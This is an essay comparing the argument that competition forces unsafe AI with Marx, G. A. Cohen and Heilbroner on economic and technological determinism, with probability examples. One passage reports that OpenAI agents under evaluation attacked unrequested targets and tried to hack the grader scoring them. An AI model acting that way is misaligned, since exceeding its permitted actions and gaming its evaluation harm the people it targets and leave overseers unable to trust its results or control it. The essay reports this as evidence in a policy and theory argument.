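# Marxism, economic determinism and the argument that competition forces unsafe AI

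## The AI race argument and the theories of history it resembles

The AI race argument is the claim that competition among AI developers or states makes unsafe development or deployment the expected outcome, whatever individual decision makers prefer. People who make this argument usually grant that the heads of companies and governments would rather avoid a disaster. They think this preference has little effect, because a company that stops to test its systems loses customers and capital to one that does not, and a state that waits fears domination by a rival.

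Social theorists made claims of this form long before the AI race argument. Karl Marx explained the succession of economic systems by the growth of people's capacity to produce. In 1967 the economist Robert Heilbroner asked whether machines make history and answered with a qualified yes. Other social scientists explained institutions by their benefits. Over decades, critics objected that no one had shown how the supposed cause produces its effect, that institutions can alter incentives, that people can choose otherwise, and that no evidence could ever count against the theory. The steps of the race argument must be set out before these objections can be applied to it.

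### The argument in six steps

"Unsafe" here describes a system that its makers build or release before they have good reason to think they can prevent serious harm. The argument then has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability will become available to someone.
2. Safety costs time or money.
3. Rivals who skip it gain.
4. Those who hold back give in or lose their place.
5. No one can change the rules in time.
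6. So unsafe deployment follows, whatever leaders want.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is an early statement of the argument that competitive environments "compel actors to deploy unsafe AIs". It uses premises 2 to 4 to argue that a company with rigorous safety procedures moves more slowly and is overtaken by a less scrupulous one, so that even companies that want to take care are drawn into the race. Its first examples are disasters in older industries, such as the Ford Pinto, which Ford rushed to market against foreign competition with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. One of its examples among AI companies is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and took a "capped-profit" form in 2019 to raise capital against richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which in turn came to accept that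 it had to sell products. The OpenAI example shows two organisations with a declared safety purpose joining the competition, but it doesn't show whether either of them released something unsafe as a result.

Hendrycks and colleagues use hypothetical figures to suggest that a state's military leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of weaponised AI if they thought that abstaining meant a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The argument depends mostly on the 99 percent figure, because leaders who thought defeat unlikely would have much less reason to take that risk.

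*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a compact version of premises 2 to 4: one company cuts its investment in safety, the others match it, and all end up with less safety than they would prefer while their relative positions barely change. The clearest source for premises 1 and 5 is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He stated premise 1 in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" and added, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." On premise 5, he argued that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and said he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

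Belief in these premises can help to make them true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It describes industry witnesses who presented AI as unavoidable, including an Nvidia executive who said the "genie" was out of the bottle, and reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that pausing it was unfeasible. Legislators who think this way will not try to change the rules. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, notes a similar loop in business, where the conviction that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first.

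### Push, likelihood and force

Writers on the AI race make claims of very different strength, sometimes in the same text. Let U stand for unsafe deployment and C for competition.

- Incentives push: P(U given C) is higher than P(U without C).
- Incentives make the outcome likely: P(U given C) is above one half.
- Incentives force it: P(U given C) is close to 1, whatever the leaders prefer.

Competition can make unsafe deployment more likely and still leave it improbable, for instance by raising its chance from 5 to 10 percent. The race argument proper requires at least the claim that unsafe deployment is likely, because it presents unsafe deployment as the expected outcome.

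Most of the direct evidence concerns competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain this pattern. The result supports premises 3 and 4, but an idealised game leaves out most of the conditions a real company faces, so it doesn't show how often real developers would give in to the pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is similarly cautious, arguing that competition does not "invariably" reduce safety because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result.

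The evidence for the middle-strength version of the argument is mostly expert opinion. For example, one anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that market forces "will likely push firms" to release models even when the firms privately expect outsized harms.

The claim that competition forces unsafe AI appears most often in writing about the United States and China. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that artificial general intelligence is unsafe but fear the other side's success more, and so are "compelled to race". The reasoning is valid if the winner takes everything and both sides believe this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the facts fit,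 because they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

An author's claims can differ from what the author's conclusion requires. Rendall and colleagues need only the claim that competition pushes toward unsafe AI. They write that a sprint to general intelligence "risks a race to the bottom" on safety, and they advise the United States to put safety first, which assumes that its government has a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues use the verb "compel", yet they recommend regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They need the claim that disaster is likely *under present rules*, and they reject premise 5. The Lowy Institute's analysis similarly ends with a call to restructure the game.

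US officials who invoke the race need a stronger claim, that rivals will probably press on whatever the United States does. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the country must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough" outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its operators'. His conclusion follows only if that claim is true. If Chinese restraint depended on American restraint, American speed would bring about the danger it is supposed to guard against.

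Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January, his argument required competition to come close to forcing the behaviour of democracies and autocracies, between which he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". It required competition only to push companies within democracies, because he thought a common legal framework could handle their race. By September, he was calling for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that commercial incentives "can make these risks more acute". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, described the race to the bottom as real but said companies could counteract it by competing on safety, though he still thought a full pause infeasible. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed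 a training run. The delay is a small test of premise 4, and it will count against the premise if Anthropic neither reverses course nor loses its competitive position. It is too early to know whether either will happen.

Unlike arguments that need an outcome only to be likely, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) needs it to be inevitable. The paper is about the full automation of the economy, which the three writers' company, Mechanize, works towards, rather than about unsafe AI. It argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. If automation were merely likely, people could still choose to try to prevent it. The paper does accept that societies can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that brings no quick advantage, such as human cloning. Even this argument therefore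 has a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for the theory to apply: the technology must offer a fast and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.

### Economic and technological determinism

Economic determinism is the view that economic structure and incentives fix the main course of social events. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Amodei's remark about the transistor is an example of technological determinism applied to AI: once the components existed, someone was going to build it. OpenAI's change of form in 2019, as Hendrycks and colleagues tell it, is an example of economic determinism, because the company needed money to keep up with its rivals and nothing in the design of neural networks required the change.

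People can hold one view without the other. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen explicitly rejects technological determinism but treats progress through free markets as inevitable. Barnett and colleagues hold both views, since they derive the future from "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Karpf (2026) gives money a central role without being a determinist. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* says that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money" and, in the same passage, that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards.

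Premises 2 to 5 are economic, since they can change without a change to any AI model. A court that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause removes part of the gain from skipping tests. Public funding for evaluation makes safety cheaper for developers. A company with patient investors can fall a year behind and keep its place in the market, and a legislature that moves quickly makes premise 5 false. Technology still plays a minor role, since engineering partly determines how long testing takes and fast progress leaves lawmakers less time. States compete for security more than profit, so "economic" fits their case only in a broad sense that covers any structure of incentives.

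That leaves premise 1 as the mainly technological one, and much of the criticism in the AI debate targets either it or the step from it to the conclusion. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, argues that people can still choose which technologies to advance ahead of others. The fullest alternative is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call the rejection of technological determinism one of its core premises. They argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from an effect on society: developers turn models into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Benefits and harms arrive at deployment, so individuals, institutions and policymakers have many points at which to intervene.

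This is a good reply to anyone who infers the social outcome directly from the capability. It is a weaker reply to premises 2 to 5, because companies compete at every stage of that chain. Narayanan and Kapoor answer premise 2 separately. They think that keeping AI under control does not look particularly hard, in which case safety would take little time or money and premise 2 would be much weaker. Events in the summer of 2026 count against part of this. Amodei recounts that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. This happened during evaluation, before deployment.

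### Three older theories and the premises they touch

Historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, holds that economic systems succeed one another because the forces of production (tools, materials, knowledge and labour power) grow. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate about determinism to Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen later restated the theory as a set of precise theses. The theory is relevant to premise 1 because Marx too expected productive capability to keep growing, and to premise 5 because in his theory law and politics largely adapt to production. Some AI commentators reason similarly. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, endorses a "technodeterminism" and fears for citizens whose governments no longer need their labour.

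Heilbroner argued that inventions arrive in a roughly fixed order and that the market then spreads them. The first claim bears on premise 1 and the second on premises 3 and 4. Barnett and colleagues rely on the same sort of evidence, listing simultaneous discoveries such as the aluminium smelting process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886. Such cases show that the invention did not depend on one particular inventor, but not that society had to fund it or use it. Smith reports that historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find that they are social products, open to democratic control.

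A functional explanation uses something's beneficial effects to explain why it exists or persists. "Companies release early because early release helps them compete" has this form, so premise 4 must explain how the advantage leads to the conduct. Managers may see the advantage and act on it, or the firms that ignore it may fail. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that Marxists who explained things by their benefits tended to leave out such a mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related argument that AI forecasts should specify the social processes through which people and institutions adopt a technology.

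An objection to one of these theories applies to the AI race argument only if the argument shares the flawed step, so resemblance alone does not refute it. If historians showed that inventions never had a fixed order, Heilbroner would lose half his case, but premise 1 would still be an observation about current systems, because several companies already build frontier AI. It is a forecast only for systems that no one has built yet. Elster's objection may not apply either, because players in the race experiment who fell behind turned to Unsafe development more often. A competitor's response to its own position is a mechanism, though the evidence for it so far comes from a game. The complaint that determinists neglect institutions is more relevant, because premise 5 is a claim about institutions. Anyone who asserts it has to explain why governments that have changed the terms of competition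 in other industries could not do so here.

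## How Marx and G. A. Cohen explain economic structure by productive power

Marx thought that governments cannot simply change the rules, because laws and property arrangements last while they suit a society's way of producing things, and people eventually replace the ones that get in the way. Like the AI race argument, his theory starts with what individuals want and do and ends with a direction for the whole society that no individual chose. G. A. Cohen restated the theory in 1978 precisely enough for critics to say which step they reject.

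### The 1859 Preface

Marx gave his best-known summary of the theory in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He wrote that people who produce things together enter into relations that are "independent of their will" and appropriate to the stage their productive forces have reached. These relations of production determine who controls labour, tools and land. Together, the relations form the economic structure, on which law and politics rest.

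This fit between forces and relations is temporary. The productive forces grow until they conflict with the relations that once helped them grow. The relations then "turn into their fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. A law that ties peasants to a lord's estate, for example, may do little harm to farming with simple tools, but it stops a factory owner from hiring them. Marx added that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that no better one replaces it until the old society has produced the material conditions for it.

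Twelve years earlier, in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx had written the more famous line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill. It is a poor guide to the theory because, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) points out in *Marx and the Machine*, Marx wrote it as an aside in a discussion of economic concepts. It is also historically inaccurate. MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch, who found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect more dues from centralised water-mills.

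### Cohen's reconstruction

G. A. Cohen developed his version in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* and later summarised it in an essay. John Roemer (1986) reprinted the essay in *Analytical Marxism*, a collection by writers who applied the methods of analytic philosophy and economics to Marx's questions.

Cohen counts people's strength, skills and technical knowledge as parts of their labour power. He measures the level of the productive forces by how little labour it takes to produce what workers must consume to keep working. If a farming household needs nine hours of a ten-hour day for this, only one hour's product is left for anything else, including supporting a ruling class. Cohen defines relations of production as relations of power over these forces. A slave has no power over their own labour or the tools they use. A serf has some power over both, and a wage worker has full power over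 their own labour but none over the factory.

Cohen's *development thesis* is that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. As Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright (1980) explain in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, he derives it from three general facts: people are at least somewhat rational, they live with scarcity, and they are intelligent enough to find better ways of working. They will therefore adopt improvements when they find them and will rarely go back to worse methods. Cohen argues that apparent counterexamples, such as the decline of the Roman Empire, do not overturn the general tendency.

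His *primacy thesis* is that relations of production are as they are because they suit the growth of the productive forces. He argues for it as follows:

1. The level of productive power determines which relations would make it grow further.
2. Relations that make productive power grow exist because they do so.
3. So the level of productive power explains the relations.

The conclusion needs both premises. If a society's religion determined which relations would raise output, premise 2 could still be true, but religion would explain the economic structure. Premise 2 also explains a structure by its benefits, and Cohen admitted that no one had yet given a good account of how those benefits bring the structure about.

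The primacy thesis also depends on the development thesis. Cohen argued that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computers, because workers educated enough to use them would revolt successfully. But slavery also rules out computers, so this incompatibility alone does not give either priority. We can conclude that slavery will give way only if we have a separate reason to expect technology to advance.

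Cohen matched levels of surplus to types of society:

| Surplus beyond the producers' basic needs | Economic structure |
| --- | --- |
| None | Society without classes |
| Some | Class society before capitalism |
| Moderately high | Capitalism |
| Massive | Society after classes |

He thought that producers with a small surplus would not freely make the sacrifices that growth requires, so growth needs a class that takes the surplus and invests it, or at least lets others invest it. At a higher level, growth needs a market that forces owners to keep accumulating.

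When relations stop suiting the forces, the ruling class defends them for a while because it benefits from them. Cohen thought that people would eventually replace them, since it is irrational to put up with avoidable scarcity, and that the replacement would be whatever structure best promoted further growth. If "fettering" means that growth stops, capitalism might never fetter the forces. Cohen came to prefer a relative meaning, in which relations fetter the forces when other relations would do better. His complaint about advanced capitalism was that firms turn gains in productivity into more goods instead of shorter hours. The relative meaning makes fettering much easier to find, but it weakens the prediction of revolution, because people may tolerate an economy that merely does less well than it could.

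The theory did produce one successful forecast. Cohen wrote in 1978 that premature attempts at socialist revolution "will eventuate in a restoration of capitalist society", and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) treats the collapse as confirmation of the theory. That is fair but limited, because Cohen gave no date. Soviet rule lasted more than 70 years, so someone in 1920 who knew how it would end would still have been badly wrong to plan on its ending soon.

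### Did Marx think that machines make history?

Many readers have taken Marx for a technological determinist. In 1921 the economist Alvin Hansen called Marxism a "technological interpretation of history", and the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin equated the development of the productive forces with the development of technology. MacKenzie separates this reading into two claims. The first is that technical change is the main cause of social change, and the second is that technical change has no social causes. He doubts that Marx held either.

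MacKenzie argues against reading the Preface as a claim that machines make history, because that reading works only if "productive forces" means technology. But the term also includes labour power, and Marx thought that human work differs from animals' work because it is conscious: an architect, unlike a bee, plans a structure before building it. MacKenzie concludes that people make history at least as much as machines do. William Shaw, who defended the determinist reading, conceded part of this when he wrote that Marx's view was really "productive-force determinism".

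MacKenzie draws on Marx's discussion of machinery in the first volume of *Capital* to address the causes of technical change. Marx argued there that social relations shaped the technology of large-scale mechanised industry, rather than the other way round. MacKenzie also questions the word "determine". Following the critic Raymond Williams, he notes that it can mean to set limits, as in the determination of a lease. Productive power would then limit what people can do without dictating which of the remaining options they choose.

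MacKenzie is right about the label, and his reading of *Capital* is a serious problem for anyone who thinks Marx saw technology as a force outside society. It is less of a problem for Cohen, who also counts labour power among the productive forces and calls knowledge the part most capable of growth. Cohen also accepts that relations of production greatly influence how the forces develop, and claims only that those relations exist because of that influence.

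An outcome can be predictable even when it depends on conscious choices. According to Jacobin, Cohen held that the future is inevitable because of what rational people will do, rather than in spite of it. Defenders of the AI race argument can say the same about executives who join the race despite disliking it. MacKenzie's point about labour power still matters for the premise that the capability will become available to someone. The productive forces behind an AI system include its builders' skills as well as chips and electricity, so the premise is partly a prediction about where those people will choose to work and on what.

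### A better life or a more productive economy

In a 1982 review of G. A. Cohen's book, the philosopher Joshua Cohen objected to the development thesis, arguing that an interest in being better off is not the same as an interest in raising productivity. A peasant can become better off by paying less rent, and a lord can do so by charging more or seizing a neighbour's land, but none of this makes the land yield more grain. Rational people who face scarcity might therefore spend centuries fighting over what they already produce.

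Levine and Wright make a similar point about feudal Europe. They think most peasants would have preferred no growth and no lords to slow growth under lords. They attribute the growth that did occur to the lords, who competed for territory and needed revenue, retainers and military equipment. This gave lords a reason to take more from their peasants and to encourage better farming. On this account, feudal relations of production created the pressure to improve technology, so Cohen cannot use that pressure as independent evidence that technology explains the relations of production.

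Levine and Wright's account of feudalism looks more like the AI race argument than Cohen's own theory does. In their account, as in the race argument, rivalry among a few powerful actors drives development that most of the people affected would not have chosen. Their account also suggests that the pressure to develop depends on the rules of competition, because lords who could not gain territory by war would have had less reason to improve their farms.

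G. A. Cohen and the philosopher Will Kymlicka replied to Joshua Cohen in a joint paper. They argued that the material environment might repeatedly put people in situations where rational individuals learn to cooperate, including in the ways that growth requires. In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Joshua Cohen granted that he had overstated his criticism, but the reply did not persuade him. He argued that scarcity alone does not create such situations or even make cooperation more likely than conflict. The defence therefore needs a further fact about the environment, and he saw no good evidence for one.

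He was right to ask for it, because the same wants can lead to very different results for a group, depending on what each person gains when others act in a certain way. The race argument is more explicit about this, since its premises include what developers gain or lose by skipping safety work. But it works only if the interaction turns out badly, so that leaders who want to avoid disaster make it more likely, whereas Cohen needed individuals who want less scarcity to succeed in reducing it. If developers can learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, as Cohen and Kymlicka thought people might, this would support the development thesis and weaken the race argument.

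### Wanting change and being able to make it

Levine and Wright's main objection is that fettering may not lead to transformation, because a class can have every reason to replace an economic system and still be unable to do it. It also needs what they call *class capacities*: the organisation, ideas and material resources to struggle for its interests.

They use the traditional Marxist account of classical China to illustrate this. On that account, existing relations of production held back further growth, but the ruling class had absorbed the merchants, and the peasants lived in scattered communities that could not act together. No group could lead a transformation, so China stagnated until Western capitalism broke the ruling class's power from outside. Historians may dispute this picture, but the argument requires only that a society can stagnate in this way.

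Cohen replied that a class able to deliver thriving production would attract allies from the rest of society, while a class unfit to govern would lack the confidence to rule for long. He also expected the troubles of capitalism to make workers more militant. Levine and Wright answer that workers can be disappointed with capitalists without being organised. Workers compete with one another in separate labour markets and divide along racial and national lines. New transport and telecommunications technology can weaken them further by letting owners spread production across countries and play groups of workers off against each other. Even workers who have the capacity to fight might decide that the struggle would require too much sacrifice.

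This seems to be the strongest objection to Cohen. His reply describes some ways interest can build capacity, but the theory requires these to outweigh everything that works in the opposite direction, and he gives no general reason to expect that.

The gap between interest and capacity partly supports the AI race argument. Even if every developer would prefer a slower pace, they may be unable to arrange one because they lack a way to check on one another or a government able to enforce an agreement. The premise that no one can change the rules in time rests on similar reasoning. But the gap also affects the claim that rivals will replace anyone who holds back, since a competitor may badly want to catch up and still lack the chips, money or researchers. Amodei's remark that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" is a claim about what rivals can do, so evidence of their ambition cannot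 establish it.

### How much the theory leaves open

G. A. Cohen later came to prefer a narrower version of the theory, which he called *restricted* historical materialism. *Inclusive* historical materialism tries to explain as much of social life as possible, including religion and art, by material and economic facts. The restricted version explains non-economic phenomena only where they matter to the economy. Religious ideas, for example, may develop independently of the economy, as long as they do not stop productive power from growing.

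Joshua Cohen thought this retreat gave up too much. He examined an even more modest version, which he called minimalism, in which productive power tends to grow and whatever social changes this growth requires will happen, but nothing more is claimed. This theory could be true and still leave out much of what people care about. For instance, he doubted that serfdom suited production better than slavery did in the late Roman Empire. If it did not, minimalism cannot explain why serfdom replaced slavery, although the difference mattered a great deal to the people who lived under them.

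The origin of capitalism raises the same problem on a larger scale. In letters about Russia late in his life, Marx denied that every country must pass through capitalism. In Joshua Cohen's reconstruction, Marx reasoned that growth at a certain stage requires larger units of production. English peasants owned small separate plots, so the realistic route to larger units was to dispossess them and hire them back as wage workers. Russian peasants held land in common and might have moved to large-scale farming without being dispossessed. On this account, growth required larger units in both countries, but earlier property relations determined whether capitalism was the way to get them. Lenin later argued that capitalism was already growing inside the Russian commune, which casts doubt on Marx's hopes for Russia but doesn't show that productive power alone determines whether capitalism develops.

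A forecast about AI can be restricted in the same way. Even if competition will keep AI capabilities growing, that does not settle how developers test their systems, who is liable for harm or which uses governments allow. Several safety regimes might be compatible with the same growth in capability. Anyone making the race argument must also show that competition rules out the safe ones.

### Slow drift and a fast race

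Wright still defended a weaker version of the development thesis, in which productive power tends to rise slowly because people occasionally make advances and seldom lose them. He, Levine and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued for what Duncan Foley (1996), in *Reconstructing Marxism Review*, calls a "weak" historical materialism, in which the productive forces have "only a shaping, not determining, role" in historical change.

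Wright illustrated the drift with a probability example in his lecture notes *Critiques & Reconstructions of Classical Historical Materialism* (2008). Suppose that a society has a 10% chance of making a productive advance in any century, and that each century is independent of the others. The chance of no advance in *n* centuries is then 0.9 to the power *n*. The notes contain some slips in the arithmetic, and the correct figures are these:

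| Time | Calculation | Chance of no advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 years | 0.9⁴ | 66% |
| 1,000 years | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
| 4,000 years | 0.9⁴⁰ | about 1.5% |

An advance becomes more likely than not only after about 660 years, but over 4,000 years it is almost certain. This is a good reply to Joshua Cohen's objection. Peasants and lords can spend most centuries fighting over the existing harvest, and productive power will still grow as long as someone occasionally finds a better method and people keep it. The reply fails if institutions keep the chance of an advance near zero, or if societies lose techniques as often as they gain them. It also does little to explain which economic structure will follow, so it defends the development thesis but not the primacy thesis.

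The race argument also infers the direction of the whole from individual motives, but its defenders usually have years or a few decades in mind. At the rate in Wright's example, the chance of an advance within ten years is about 1%. For unsafe deployment to be more likely than not within five years, its chance must be about 13% each year, more than a hundred times Wright's rate.

That isn't absurd, because several developers are trying at once. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance per year of releasing an unsafe system, the chance that at least one would do so within five years would be about 72%. But the companies' chances aren't independent, because a serious accident or a new law could make them all more careful at the same time, and one company's reckless release could make them all less careful.

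Someone who believes in slow drift can ignore most obstacles, because an empire that blocks new techniques for a century hardly matters over 4,000 years. But a safety law that holds for ten years would prove a five-year forecast of unsafe deployment wrong. Evidence that competition pushes in a certain direction is enough for Wright, but the race argument also needs evidence about speed. Its defenders have to estimate how often companies under pressure release inadequately tested systems, and how long laws and agreements hold compared with the time developers need to build something dangerous. The race experiment gives evidence of direction but doesn't provide a yearly rate.

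A defender might instead claim that if competition goes on long enough, some developer will eventually release something unsafe. If the chance each year is constant, this is nearly certain, for the same reason that Wright's advance is. But the chance could fall, because people can use the time to learn how to make AI safer. If it began at 10% a year and halved every year, the chance of there *ever* being an unsafe release would be about 19%. This claim therefore needs evidence that safety methods will not improve fast enough, and it gives no reason to think that a delay would be pointless.

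## Heilbroner on the order of inventions and the market that spreads them

Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill contains two claims: that machines come in a certain order, and that each brings its own kind of society. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967), an economist at the New School for Social Research, asked first why technology develops in the sequence it does, and then how the technology of production shapes the society that uses it. He left out the technology of war, so his essay supports claims about a race between companies more than claims about a race between states.

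### The case for a fixed order

Heilbroner thought that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot build hydroelectric plants until it has mastered steam, or nuclear plants until it has lived with electricity. He restricted this claim to societies that want to develop and apply productive technology, and he admitted he knew of no empirical studies of the question. He instead offered three signs of a fixed order.

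One sign was simultaneous invention. When people who work separately invent the same thing at about the same time, they seem to be moving along a shared frontier of knowledge. Inventions that serve the same purpose also tend to arrive in groups. Heilbroner quoted S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who counted 21 fundamentally different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Another sign was the absence of leaps. No one was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. The last sign was predictability. Heilbroner believed that many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years, although no one could give "timetables" of discovery.

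Predictability is the weakest of these, because people can be willing to make forecasts without being good at it, and one of Heilbroner's footnotes refers to a catalogue of mistaken ones. The absence of leaps depends partly on hindsight. Simultaneous invention is better evidence, but it reflects effort as well as knowledge. Suppose 20 teams are working on a problem, and each independently has a 10% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 88%, and the chance that two or more succeed is 61%. With two teams, the figures fall to 19% and 1%. The state of knowledge is the same in both cases, but the number of people trying is different, and that depends on who will pay them. Gilfillan's counts also raise a problem, since 21 ways of flying do not look like a single avenue.

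Heilbroner also described two constraints that would produce a fixed order of inventions: the knowledge an age has accumulated and what its industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large and fairly accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to one in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to adapt their products to a new machine, which takes specialised firms and the large stock of capital they depend on.

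These constraints apply to AI, which people couldn't build until they had enough powerful chips. But the constraints determine only the earliest date people could build something, and people may build it much later or not at all. As Heilbroner noted, the hand-mill required far less than the most advanced medieval knowledge.

### What a technology requires of workers and managers

Heilbroner found that a technology shapes society by requiring a particular kind of workforce and a particular kind of supervision. The hand-mill, by which he meant late medieval technology in general, suited craftsmen who worked at home or in small workshops and kept irregular hours. Steam-powered factories needed less skilled workers, all in one place and on a strict schedule, because the work started and stopped with the machinery. A master could oversee the men in a workshop, but a factory needed managers, and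 more intricate production needed more elaborate controls.

Heilbroner did not think this took him as far as Marx's industrial capitalist. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but used much the same machinery as older capitalist countries, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. He also repeated Gilfillan's warning about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. Women worked in Japanese offices too, with almost no help from typewriters. Designers also have to consider how educated and expensive workers are, so machines reflect working relationships as well as shaping them.

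Heilbroner called the remaining position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James. It let him predict that a society with computers would have technicians and bureaucrats, but not whether it would have capitalists or commissars. Someone applying the same approach to AI could predict that advanced systems will need data centres and people to run them, but not how carefully those people will test the systems.

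### When machines seem to make history

Heilbroner then turned to the objections he had put off. Some societies put little effort into invention, and he thought scholars knew very little about why. Societies that do invent respond to rewards. French and English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system did not spread there for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no tradition of guilds. New machines also have to suit the society they enter. Slavery seems to have discouraged machinery, for example, and mass production is of little use without a mass market.

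These objections tempted Heilbroner to drop determinism altogether, but he instead asked when it would seem true. His answer was the West since about 1700. Capitalism gave inventors a systematic reason to work on production, so he thought that inventor-manufacturers produced the steam-mill as much as the steam-mill produced the capitalist. The market then governed which inventions spread. No one planned the result, so people experienced technical change as an impersonal force. Governments that believed in laissez-faire did little to soften its effects, and the growth of science also drove technical change.

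Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, "that of high capitalism and low socialism". By low socialism he seems to have meant the kind that, like capitalism, aims mainly at maximising output or minimising costs. In this period people have released the forces of technical change, but their means of controlling technology are "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until public control was far greater than in 1967, and he thought society was moving towards more deliberate control.

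On Heilbroner's account, technology looks autonomous partly because public control is weak. His essay therefore doesn't support the claim that governments cannot control AI because technology is autonomous, which reverses his explanation. Public control of AI may still be hard to achieve for other reasons, such as rivalry between states.

Later readers have often made Heilbroner sound more deterministic than he was. In the 1994 collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, which Smith edited with Leo Marx, Bruce Bimber calls theories "nomological" if they posit a law-like relation between technological causes and social effects, and a review of the book treats Heilbroner's essay as a typical example. The label fits his remarks about workers and managers better than his conclusion. Brian Martin, who reviewed the same collection, reads the essay as saying that technology develops in one direction,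 but only under capitalism. Martin's reading is closer, but Heilbroner also included socialist economies that maximise output, and he meant the fixed order of inventions to hold for any society that wanted productive technology.

Heilbroner revisited the subject in a new chapter in the same collection, "Technological Determinism Revisited". Martin describes him as "backtracking" towards a soft determinism in which technology and society influence each other. The change seems to be mostly one of emphasis. Heilbroner had already used the phrase "soft determinism" in the 1967 essay and said that machines reflect social relations, but he treated mutual influence as a qualification to a theory that it had become central to by 1994. Martin says soft determinism is also the standard position among historians of technology.

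### The Mechanize essay and what it leaves out

In October 2025 Barnett and colleagues revived Heilbroner's claim about the order of inventions in stronger terms. They wrote that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. Much of their evidence resembles Heilbroner's, and both essays cite the sociologist Robert Merton on simultaneous discovery.

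| | Heilbroner, 1967 | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous invention | Merton's research; groups of related inventions | Merton's research; the telephone (1876), aluminium smelting (1886), the jet engine (1937) |
| Prerequisites | Metalworking before steam engines | Lens grinding before telescopes |
| Separate societies | Science developed in roughly parallel stages in a few cultures, a point he called very uncertain | Aztecs and Spaniards both had irrigation, currency, the number zero and standing armies |
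| Prediction | Broad capabilities, with no timetable | Automation of virtually all jobs, with no timetable |
| Effects on society | Kinds of work and supervision | Social structures, including monarchy and bureaucracy |
| Human choice | Rewards help to decide which fields advance | Barriers only delay the outcome |

The theories differ most in when they apply. Heilbroner's applies to societies with a powerful market and weak public control, while Barnett and colleagues' applies to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Barnett and colleagues can therefore treat Aztec Mexico as evidence, although it had none of the capitalist institutions that Heilbroner thought made technical change look automatic. Their condition also removes the possibility that made Heilbroner's determinism temporary, that a society might learn to control its technology.

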